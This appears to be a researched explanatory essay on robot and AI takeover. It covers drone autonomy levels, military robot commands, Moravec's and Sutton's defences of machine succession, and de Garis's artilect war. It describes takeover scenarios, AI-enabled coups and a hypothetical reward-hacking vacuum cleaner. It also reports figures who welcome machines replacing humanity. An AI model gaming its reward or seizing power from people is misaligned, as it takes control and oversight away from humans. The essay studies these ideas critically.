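# Fears of a military robot takeover, and how they differ from the ordinary aims of robotics

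## What does it mean to say that robots could take over?

A robot takeover is a hypothetical event in which machines come to hold the power that people now hold. The idea is as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, about manufactured workers who revolt. In ordinary speech, "the robots are taking over" can mean at least four things, only one of which necessarily involves a revolt by machines.

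| What "takeover" means | Who has the aim | Is force needed? | Who rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace human workers | Employers who want work done faster or more cheaply | No | The people and institutions that ruled before |
| Machines succeed humanity as the dominant beings (succession) | Perhaps some people, perhaps the machines, perhaps nobody | Not necessarily: people might hand over control, or lose it slowly | Machines |
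| Machines seize power by force on their own account | The machines | Yes | Machines |
| People seize power using machines | A person or a small group | Usually, though a believable threat may do | That person or group |

Most of the confusion is in the last column. A company could automate every job it has, and its owners would still own it, answer to the same courts and pay tax to the same government. Mass unemployment would badly disrupt politics, but it would not in itself change who rules. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power with the help of AI systems. People still rule afterwards, though far fewer of them, and the machines may have followed their instructions exactly.

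Succession, in which machines replace humans in charge, could happen through a violent seizure of power, but it could also be peaceful. People might have fewer and fewer children, or leave one decision after another to machines until they made no important decisions themselves. Some writers find the prospect of a peaceful succession attractive.

A related term, "AI takeover", means AI systems gaining decisive control over human affairs against human wishes. It need not involve robots, since software can move money, break into networks and persuade people without a body.

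The four meanings can overlap. An army that swaps infantry for machines is replacing workers and also removing people who might have refused an order to fire on their own parliament.

### Robots, automation, autonomy and misalignment

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of a program. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, detects a table leg and steers round it. *Robotics* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for the field, similarly defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves itself, handles things or positions them.

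The security scholar Armin Krishnan argued in Robohub's *Robots, soldiers and cyborgs* (2014) that if robots are programmable machines that sense and interact with their environment, then cruise missiles, drones and air defence systems are already robots, even though they look little like the ones in films.

Automation means having a machine do a defined task that a person would otherwise do. The standard example is a welding arm in a car factory, which an engineer programs to follow the same seam on every car body, so the factory needs fewer welders. Much automation involves no robot, such as payroll software that does a clerk's calculations. Some robots, such as Mars rovers, don't automate anyone's job because they do work that no person would otherwise have done.

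Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses its actions without a person directing each one. A welding arm has little autonomy, while a robot vacuum cleaner has more because it plans its own route through a room its engineers have never seen. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks" based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. It suggests grading autonomy by how good the machine's decisions are and how independent it is of people.

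The word "intended" is important in that definition. A machine that is autonomous in the engineers' sense can choose how to pursue a goal but not the goal itself, so a vacuum cleaner with excellent autonomy cleans the floor very well. In politics, an autonomous people sets its own goals. Readers can easily mistake the first sense for the second, and a report about autonomous drones can then turn into a story about drones that disobey.

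The relevant kind of disobedience would come from misalignment, a mismatch between the aims an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. Suppose the makers of a vacuum cleaner train its software to pick up as much dust as possible. The software might learn to tip its bin out on the carpet and collect the same dust again. The machine would then score well on the measure its makers chose, without any malfunction.

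Misalignment differs from an ordinary fault, such as a flat battery, and also from misuse. If a burglar hacks the vacuum cleaner's camera to look round a house, the machine is serving the burglar's aims instead of the owner's. Machines would have to be extremely misaligned to seize power on their own account, but people could carry out a coup using machines that are not misaligned.

### One drone, from remote control to choosing its own target

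An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The usual example is a drone that finds its own target. A small attack drone that a soldier can carry could become autonomous gradually, through changes to only its software and its orders.

A pilot watching a video feed can steer a drone into its target by radio. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets out the US Department of Defense's rules, calls such a drone a remotely operated platform. Under the strict ISO vocabulary, a machine that a person steers through every movement is a "robotic device", not a robot.

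If the radio link is jammed, the pilot loses control of the drone, so the next addition is software that can finish the attack alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, places real weapons along this range. It gives the example of early versions of the American Switchblade 600. A person flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control at the final dive, when it could follow the chosen target even if the link was cut.

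In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, pick out and rank targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. Human operators still made the final selection on their screens. The Pentagon considers this kind of weapon semi-autonomous because it attacks only targets an operator has selected.

If the drone also searches for targets but needs a person's approval before it strikes, specialists say there is a human "in the loop". If it can strike without approval but a person can still call off the attack, the human is "on the loop". The Pentagon calls such a drone "operator-supervised", and it already counts as an autonomous weapon. In the final case, no one supervises the drone. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence described a drone of this kind, the V2U, which Russia deployed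 in February 2025 and which can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

The later steps may need no new hardware. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person must make the final call on each attack. The drones' level of autonomy therefore depends on company design and operating procedure, and both can change.

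Outsiders may also be unable to tell which level a drone is working at. A 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to any operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, which the manufacturer disputes.

Some cases are hard to classify even with full information, and most of these depend on what it means for a person to have "selected" a target. Under the US directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank. The UN's expert group on these weapons made nearly the same distinction at its last session of 2026. A United Nations transcript contrasts a group of targets that personnel have determined themselves with a class of targets within which the system decides what to attack.

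Just Security tests the rule with the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether a person has still selected the targets if the drones then look for the tanks one by one.

There is more agreement on what an autonomous weapon is than the public argument suggests. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. The draft definition from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants much stricter limits than the group has agreed, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental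 Experts* (2026) calls the group's definition "workable and principled". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments have not agreed on the law. In November they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument, with no mandate to make it binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

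These weapons are not new. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters, arguably met the Pentagon's definition in the early 1990s. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already in use against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

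The US military is moving towards less human supervision of AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in place of systems in which a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice rather than the future the doctrine envisions.

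Even for the most autonomous drone in this series, people chose the war, the side, the area, the kinds of object that count as targets and the moment of launch. The drone may well kill the wrong people, which is the main worry of the lawyers and diplomats who work on these weapons. But a takeover by machines on their own account would require them to choose their own aims, which is very different from choosing a target.

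### What "military" adds

A single armed drone, however clever, is a weapon without the organisation that lets a military keep using weapons. People in a military supply it, repair what breaks, decide where it goes next and carry out those decisions.

The newest American example shows that much of what a robot force needs has little to do with the machines. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide drones and robots for all the US armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists what its planners have to do first. They must direct the services on career fields for robotics, confer with Congress about powers to buy equipment, and nominate a four-star commander by 7 January 2027, so that the command can begin operating by 1 October 2027.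 A new command of this rank also needs authority in law, though according to the memo the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. A robot force that no longer obeyed its human commanders would have to take over this system of staffing, purchasing and command, build a substitute, or win before its spare parts ran out.

Destroying things is the part that machines already do well. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine. (The figure is for drones in general, including those that people fly by remote control.)

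Ruling a country is a different task from conquering it. To hold a road, a force has to stay on it, decide who may pass, and be fed or recharged in the meantime. If it wants to hold a government, it also has to keep the ministries working and the taxes coming in, which takes either the obedience of a great many people or machines that can do their work. This is easier for plotters inside a state than for an outside conqueror, human or machine, because the plotters start with a state that already functions.

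Holding a population down is also closer to policing than to war. This makes it somewhat relevant that the ICRC working paper includes a warning that autonomous weapons built to attack people, once they exist, risk being used for law enforcement.

### Predicting, fearing, accepting and wanting

Writers on takeover also differ in their attitude to it, and people confuse these attitudes at least as often as they confuse the meanings. Predicting a takeover means believing that it will probably happen. Fearing it means thinking that it would be bad and is likely enough to worry about. That chance can be small, as the chance of a fire is for most people who insure their house against one. Accepting a takeover means being willing to let it happen. Wanting it means thinking the result would be good, and perhaps working to bring it about.

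None of these implies the others. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, both predicted succession and welcomed it. Someone else might predict it with dread, or want it but doubt that it will happen. Acceptance is the most ambiguous of the four, because it covers both people who think nobody can stop the process and people who can imagine stopping it but consider the benefits of advanced machines worth the risk.

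A scientist who says that machines will outstrip us within fifty years is making a prediction. A headline writer who reports this as the scientist wanting robots to replace us has added the wish. The same person can also have different attitudes toward different kinds of takeover. An engineer can want machines to replace welders, fear a coup, and never have thought about machines succeeding humanity.

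Why did some researchers hope for machine successors while others expected a war? How much does either view have to do with what most roboticists are trying to build? Could machines take power by force for their own purposes, or could a few people use robot forces to take it? How has the public learned about the danger, and how much of the fear does the evidence support?

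## Why have some researchers welcomed machines as successors to humanity?

Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist who welcomed machines as humanity's successors, spent his working life building robots. He ran the university's Mobile Robot Laboratory from 1980. He forecast this succession in a 1988 book, *Mind Children*, and in a series of papers in the early 1990s.

He recognized how limited the robots of his day were. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 interview for *Wired*, quotes him on the machine he finished in 1979 after ten years of work. It reached its destination on about three runs in four and took five hours to cover 90 feet.

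### Four generations of robots

Moravec's forecast started from the difficulty early artificial intelligence had with seeing and moving. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, recalled that computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems by 1965. But when researchers attached cameras and arms to their computers a few years later, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He explained that animals have evolved to be extremely good at seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people do it rather badly. So a machine could match a chess master's reasoning long before it matched a toddler's ability to see and move.

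To estimate how long the rest would take, Moravec compared computer vision programs with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. He reckoned that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do a retina's job. For the whole brain, he scaled this up 10,000 times, to ten trillion a second. Computers had been getting a thousand times faster every twenty years, so he expected the hardware to match a brain in less than fifty years.

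He divided the period until then into four generations of "universal robot", a machine that does different jobs by running different programs, as a personal computer does. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Generation | Dates | MIPS | Moravec's comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moves around, finds objects and handles them |
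| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns from its own successes and failures |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulates a task before doing it |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 (1993) or 30,000,000 (1994) | Human | Reasons about the world it simulates |

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) illustrated the differences between generations of robots with one that bangs its elbow while making beef Stroganoff. The owner of a first-generation robot has to find it somewhere else to work or ask the manufacturer for new software. A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step, and every collision lowers the score of the method it has just used, so after enough collisions it switches to the other hand. A third-generation robot bangs its elbow many times in simulation, then cooks the real meal correctly. By the fourth generation, an owner could give the robot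 a purpose as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and it would write its own program to achieve it.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) raised the table's human-level figure tenfold but kept the same dates. The lower figure may have been a slip, since every other step multiplies computing power by about thirty, and ten trillion calculations a second is already 10 million MIPS. Even a real tenfold error would have shifted the forecast by less than seven years, at a growth rate of a thousandfold every twenty years.

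### How the timetable looks in 2026

By this timetable, 2026 falls in the middle of the third generation. Both the computing power and the reasoning came earlier than Moravec expected. A single graphics card sold for video games can do more than ten trillion calculations a second, which was his figure for a whole brain (although a calculation on such a card isn't quite the same as an instruction in his table). He expected superhuman reasoning programs in about 2033, and AI systems already prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

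Household robots have developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. He told Platt that the market would grow quickly once customers could take a robot out of the box, show it a job and trust it not to do silly things, and he expected machines able to clean bathrooms and repair cars by around 2010. Sixteen years after that date, the robot people are most likely to have at home is a vacuum cleaner. Companies have begun to use humanoid robots in factories and warehouses, but all-purpose household robots are not yet a common purchase.

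The abilities have also arrived in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. Researchers now routinely train robots in simulation, and some robots accept instructions in everyday language, which he did not expect until the fourth generation. Yet these same robots can be much less dependable than a person at tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, a first-generation task in his scheme.

In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from the early 1990s, Blair asked why robot hardware lagged behind artificial intelligence. Moravec replied that the mechanics were pretty good but the computation wasn't up to it. Computation has since passed the level he called for and robots still lag, so computation can't have been the only thing missing. His observation that the physical world is the hard part has held up better than his predicted dates.

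In the 1970s he thought that machines might match people by the mid-1980s, which he cheerfully admitted was too early. He gave his later projection odds of at least 50 percent.

### Retirement for everyone, then growth in space

Moravec expected that by around 2040 robots would be able to do every job at least as well as people. Whole companies would run without human staff, from the assembly line to management. He saw that this could wreck an economy, because robots make goods but don't buy them. Once people no longer earned wages in farming and manufacturing, money would pile up with the owners of those industries, and in the extreme case the robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

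His remedy was for governments to tax the robot industries and pay the money out as a pension, through something like the American social security system, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He told Blair that redistribution was the only answer, despite his own free-market reflexes. He also thought it likely, since the people living off services would greatly outnumber the owners and could vote to change the system. He credited James Albus, head of automation at what was then the US National Bureau of Standards, with the alternative of giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries.

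Up to this point Moravec was describing the replacement of workers. Humans would still vote, own property and set the taxes. (They might also lose control gradually through ordinary automation, without any rebellion.)

In Moravec's forecast, machines would succeed humanity in space. High taxes on large, dangerous plants would push companies off the Earth, as would the need for enormous research projects to keep up with competitors. A small "seed" colony could land on an asteroid and build a factory out of local material, and the factory could build more robots. Some parent companies would then go bankrupt and leave their research divisions in space without supervision. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" in the interview with Platt.

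People who had converted themselves into machines would join these orphaned companies, and he called both kinds "Exes". They would continually redesign themselves and compete for matter and energy. Eventually they would turn more and more of the solar system into computing machinery, in a sphere that expanded towards the Earth.

### Do his safeguards fit his forecast?

Moravec proposed several protections for the people left behind, but the 1993 paper also contains reasons each of them would weaken.

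Only humans would vote, as he saw no motive for extending the vote to robots. He thought people should have few qualms about keeping even superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build a robot to enjoy its role. Voters would use their power to protect their pensions. Yet he also expected robot companies, competing for customers, to model human psychology so well that they could steer people as adults redirect toddlers, which would make the human vote a weak check on them.

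Every robot company would also have built-in laws, an elaborate version of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Powerful software would draw up plans, and much simpler software would score the possible outcomes as good or bad. Moravec thought that companies built this way would have no desire to cheat, but that they might find "creative interpretations" of the laws, so people would need a period of tuning to convey what the laws intended. He expected some of what is now called misalignment and hoped to correct it in time. But the laws would rarely apply to companies far from humans and taxes, which would go on altering themselves with no voters to direct them.

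"Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue, by refusing it services or by using force, and antitrust rules would split up companies that grew too big. He suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but the defenders would belong to what he called Earth's "tame economy", and he expected the space frontier to develop faster.

Under Moravec's scheme, dangerous machines would have to stay off the Earth. Anyone who wanted to become a machine of unlimited power would give up their legal standing as a human, including their vote and pension, and leave with a severance payment. This would protect people on Earth only as long as whatever develops in space has no use for the planet. Moravec wrote in the same paper that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and he thought this might routinely happen to humans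 who stayed too long on Earth before converting.

In 1991 Moravec had imagined the Earth as a nature preserve, paid for from space, with meek humans living on it. By 1995 he was telling Platt, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." His safeguards are consistent with that forecast only if they were meant to delay the end and give humans a pleasant century or so, rather than keep them in charge. His own dates support this reading, because he put the comfortable retirement at around 2050 and the expansion in space at 2100 and beyond.

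Platt objected that a second set of rules, to deal with robots that broke the first set, still looked unstable, and Moravec agreed that it was. Moravec added that everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws governing them, and that this would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

### Why he was cheerful about it

Moravec's most frequent reason for welcoming the machines was that they would be our children. He argued that people inherit through both DNA and culture, and that the cultural inheritance already contains much more information. Once robots were fully intelligent, culture could carry on without biology. If they learned our skills and took on our values, they would be "the children of our minds", and he saw their rise as no more an extinction than the arrival of any new generation.

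In Moravec's forecast, the machines help cause the disappearance of the humans they replace, and there may be no later human generation. The analogy with children leaves this out, since children replace their parents without causing their deaths, and humanity continues.

He also wanted to escape human limits. People make poor scientists, he told Platt, because they need years of unnatural training and then start to deteriorate just as they begin to understand things. Their Stone Age brains are suited to villages of 200, but they live in cities of millions. He didn't think humans had to stay behind as spectators. He described an operation in which a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that imitates it, lets the patient compare the two and then cuts the tissue away. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the mind is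 running on a computer.

Another motive was survival. Humanity would eventually face something it could not handle, such as an ice age, a comet, an incurable disease or an unstable sun, and beings that had changed themselves fundamentally might live through it. This is a good argument for having descendants, or backups, in more than one place, but it doesn't show that they should displace the people who stay at home.

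Moravec also thought that nobody could stop the process. He said that people like him might have a little influence, but they were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that reversing the growth of technology would leave most of us starving. That is a reason to accept succession, but not to want it. It is also hard to reconcile with his belief that good laws would decide everything, since laws can't matter very much if people have so little influence over the process.

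Finally, Moravec was bored with humanity. He asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and said that what came next would have far more interesting stories. Platt suspected that this was his main reason, and that he might have wished for this future before he devised his proofs. Moravec didn't entirely deny that. He called his commitment to robots obsessive, and told Blair that as a child he had been very disappointed to learn he wasn't a robot.

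### Little war, and a painless takeover

Moravec expected few battles in space because, he told Platt, fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces". In the papers he added that superintelligent machines would foresee the outcome of most conflicts and settle them by surrender, compromise or merger. They would also live a very long time and remember everyone they dealt with, so they would benefit from a reputation for decency. He accepted that occasional clashes might destroy some of those involved. Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, expected a war among humans over whether to build such machines.

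This argument is reasonable for rivals of roughly equal strength, but it gives humans much less reassurance. Overpowering a far weaker opponent takes little effort, leaves the winner in no danger from third parties, and may not hurt its reputation with anyone it needs to trade with. By Moravec's account, the machines in space would be so far ahead that people would hardly count as opponents.

That gap is also why Moravec thought that "the takeover will be swift and painless". In Platt's paraphrase, we wouldn't know what hit us. Moravec also predicted that the machines would take an interest in us as their origins, much as biologists are interested in the origins of life, and would re-create human civilisation as a simulation, which he regarded as a kind of preservation. For anyone who does not regard a simulated copy as survival, this is a quick AI takeover in which people have no say, although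 it involves no robot army or hatred of humans.

### Weizenbaum's and Penrose's replies

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, was Moravec's angriest critic. Platt reports, second-hand, that he called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum explained the comparison himself in a 1998 conversation, which Pörksen (2023) published in English in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. He did not think Moravec was a Nazi, or that people needed to fear becoming the pets of robots. He thought such machines, if they were possible at all, were many generations away.

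He worried about the spreading idea that a human being is nothing but an information-processing machine. He argued that the worst crimes of the twentieth century became possible because the perpetrators had first denied the humanity of their victims, as the Nazis did when they called Jews vermin. He thought that calling people "meat machines", a phrase he attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, made the possible end of humanity seem bearable in the same way. He accepted the metaphor as a research tool and objected only to the words "nothing but". He also rejected the claim of kinship between humans and machines. Every person is the product of a particular life in a particular society, he argued, so a machine with a different history could never be a human being, however much it looked like one.

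Pörksen objected that people have compared themselves to clocks and steam engines for centuries, and that nobody is powerless to resist a metaphor. That seems fair as far as it goes, and the comparison fits Moravec poorly, since he wanted everyone to have a pension. Weizenbaum's doubts about timing also look weaker now. But his main objection doesn't depend on when, or whether, the robots come, because someone who already considers humans obsolete has less reason to insist on safeguards for them.

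The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He found some of it "horrific" and complained that Moravec did not separate established fact from wild speculation. His central point was that Moravec had assumed an answer to a question that is still open, namely how computation relates to the conscious mind. Penrose distinguished three positions, and each leads to a different future:

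- If all thought is computation, and consciousness comes with it, machines will eventually outdo us, and people will have to face something like Moravec's picture.
- If a computer can imitate a brain without being conscious, as the philosopher John Searle's work suggests, machines could still take over, and "insentient robots" would rule the planet.
- If conscious thought involves something that no computer can reproduce, which was Penrose's own view, machines will never truly understand anything, and humans will go on supplying the guidance.

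Penrose's view is less reassuring now than it was in 1990. Machines have become very good at work that he would have said required understanding, and a machine without understanding could still take power if it could do everything that understanding is for. That possibility should have troubled Moravec, who wanted successors with more interesting stories than ours, because on Penrose's view no conscious being would live those stories.

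His reply, according to Platt, was that a robot could act conscious and say it was conscious, and no one could prove otherwise. That is probably right, but no one could prove that the robot was conscious either. Penrose made a similar point about the brain surgery. The patient is supposed to confirm at each stage that nothing has changed, but as the operation goes on there may be less and less of the patient left to notice a change.

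### Is buying a household robot a form of consent?

Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who did not welcome this progress. "They'll get used to it", he replied. He then insisted that nobody would force anything on anyone, because the change would come through the market. People would choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learned, then to one that claimed to be conscious, and then to an intelligent one that told them, out of love, why they shouldn't do what they wanted. He expected them to say yes each time. Platt replied that this would be fine until the machines escaped human control and destroyed us.

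The retort is a good one and can be taken further. Someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom has agreed only to have the bathroom cleaned. At no step in the series can the buyer accept or refuse the end result, and people who never buy a robot get the same future as everyone else. By the last step, the product is advising the customer on what to want. The machines that finally overrun the Earth in Moravec's story aren't household robots but descendants of the research divisions of bankrupt companies, which no consumer chose.

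In the same conversation, Moravec said that progress "is inflicted on people" just as evolution is. That description fits his forecast better than the one about choice.

### Richard Sutton's argument from inevitability

The most distinguished current defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward and penalty, much as Moravec's second-generation robot was to learn from its bruised elbow. He has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. His views are on record in his own words. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, and gave a four-step argument:

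1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The last is the most open to doubt, because intelligence is only one source of power, and the cleverest people alive do not run most governments. The conclusion is also broader than it first sounds, because Sutton includes "augmented humans" among the possible successors, which would cover a future in which our grandchildren have computers in their heads.

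Sutton encourages people to feel good about succession, though he doesn't claim that every succession would be good. He describes a universe that went from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now producing designed beings. He thinks we can choose whether to see those beings as our offspring or as horrifying strangers.

Patel answered that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power. The Nazis were human, but people who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would not happily give it power. He also compared AI to past upheavals. Someone living under the tsar might have wanted change, but would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting the Bolshevik Revolution. Sutton replied that most people have little control over the world's direction anyway, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". He said that humanity's record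 may be the best so far but is far from perfect, and that we should avoid feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. He agreed that parents can teach children good principles, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

That last condition is important and hard to reconcile with his four steps. If succession will happen whatever anyone decides, a person who says no cannot change the outcome. Moravec faced the same problem with his household robots.

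Moravec and Sutton differ sharply about how to treat the machines. Moravec wanted them disenfranchised and content. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued at a 2023 conference in Toronto that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Sutton said that some might be more like citizens than tools, and that their goals need not match ours any more than our neighbours' goals do. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agreed with much of this and objected to the assumption that smarter beings exterminate less smart ones, saying he saw virtually no instances of this in history. Sutton said he too wanted to avoid dominance.

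If Sutton is right about slavery, Moravec's main safeguards would be wrong even if they worked. But Sutton offers little to replace them. In the abstract for his February talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he opposes centralised control based on fear and recommends decentralised cooperation. Cooperation among humans works partly because no one person is vastly stronger than all the others. Sutton predicts in his third and fourth steps that this will stop being true.

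Sutton made his most startling remark to David A. Price, who wrote about it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes it from Price's essay. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, Sutton said, "I think it would be OK". He was presumably referring to our being surpassed or dying out, since he had just observed that most species go extinct. The remark is conditional and falls well short of the secret hope in Landymore's headline. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, Sutton has also described his philosophy as a hobby and spends his days programming learning algorithms.

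### What Larry Page is supposed to have said

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had far more power over AI development than Moravec or Sutton, but the evidence about his views is much weaker because all of it comes from other people's accounts of what he said in private.

The physicist Max Tegmark recounts one argument for this view in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to Landymore's summary, Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes the same *Wall Street Journal* essay as Landymore, adds that Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that people should let the best minds win.

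Musk's own accounts go further. He told an interviewer that Page wanted to create a "digital god" as soon as possible, according to Fortune (2023). In 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to start. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes him as saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people.

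Accounts differ even on the date of the quarrel. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. A Business Insider report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) puts it at Musk's party in 2015, and Slashdot's summary dates Page's remarks to 2017. There may have been more than one argument.

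Musk also had a stake in the story, because he was telling the court that he had founded OpenAI as a charitable counterweight to a reckless Google and that its leaders had betrayed this purpose. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not show whether he remembered Page's words correctly. Tegmark's account came out years before the lawsuit, so it is fairly likely that Page did defend digital successors in some form. Musk is the only source for the claim that Page would not mind the death of everyone on Earth.

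### How common is the view now?

Price calls people who think this way the "Cheerful Apocalyptics" and considers theirs a niche position with some influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, similarly told him that few people believe humans should get out of the way, but that those few hold positions of great influence. Lanier's estimate is an insider's impression, and no one seems to have counted these believers.

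Some critics regard the idea as a religious hope expressed in technical terms. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, traces the present dream of escaping the body back to Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 1995, Platt remarked that Moravec was in effect proposing to build a god that would love us and raise us from the dead. Moravec said that his ideas about resurrection were not so different from those of early theologians. The resemblance to religion may explain some of the idea's appeal, but it can't show that the forecast is false.

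The AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella defends a more careful version. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", and argues that humans will not always be the only bearers of moral value. Landymore replies that people like Faggella treat humanity as expendable and yet give it a crucial cosmic role as a stepping stone. There is little contradiction in this, since humanity could be essential to creating its successors but no longer needed once they exist.

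"Worthy" is the harder part. It suggests a test that a successor could fail, which neither Moravec's boulder nor Sutton's four steps allows for. The test would have to settle whether the machine was conscious and whether its values would last once it no longer needed us, and people would have to run it while they could still refuse to hand over control.

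## Why did others expect war or domination?

Hugo de Garis spent nearly two decades trying to build artificial brains. Like Moravec, he thought machines would far surpass people, but he expected a war over whether to build them. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, he predicted that this war would come late this century and kill billions. Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, expected machines to dominate people much as people dominate cattle.

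### Three camps and a first strike

De Garis calls a godlike machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He expects the world to divide over whether to build artilects as bitterly as it divided over who should own capital in the twentieth century. He calls the people in favour "Cosmists", after the cosmos, and the people against "Terrans", after the Earth. A smaller group, the "Cyborgs", want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

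The Terrans fear that artilects might come to see people as pests and could easily get rid of them. De Garis (2001), in the book version of *The Artilect War*, compared this to a person swatting a mosquito without admiring its billions of intricate cells. He argued that nobody could rule out this danger, because artilects would be too complex to design. Engineers would have to evolve them by making random changes, testing the results and keeping the best, as he did with his own circuits. This can produce a working machine that nobody understands, so nobody could promise how it would behave.

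The war then comes about through timing:

1. Household robots get noticeably cleverer every year, and their owners begin to wonder where it will stop.
2. Political parties form around the three camps. Extremists assassinate the heads of companies and burn down robot factories.
3. The Terrans realise that they could not win a fight against finished artilects, so they have to strike while their enemies are still human.
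4. They seize control of the world government, which de Garis expects to exist by mid-century, and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. They consider a few million deaths a fair price for saving billions.
5. The Cosmists have read the same arguments, and are armed and waiting.

Both sides in this war are human, and it could start before anyone builds an artilect. The side trying to prevent a machine takeover seizes power by force.

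In the 2001 book, governments ban machines above a certain level of intelligence after some disaster, such as a household robot poisoning its owners. Some Cosmists escape to an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order, and arm themselves with plagues of microscopic machines. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other. De Garis called this speculation and said the details mattered little, since most of the scenarios he could imagine ended in "gigadeath", his word for deaths in the billions.

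Some Cyborgs hope to avoid the war by having everyone become an artilect. De Garis thinks this is naive because people would not all convert at the same speed. He estimates that engineered matter the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the computing power of a brain, so a Cyborg could look human and be almost entirely machine. The Terrans would panic sooner if they couldn't tell who was a Cyborg.

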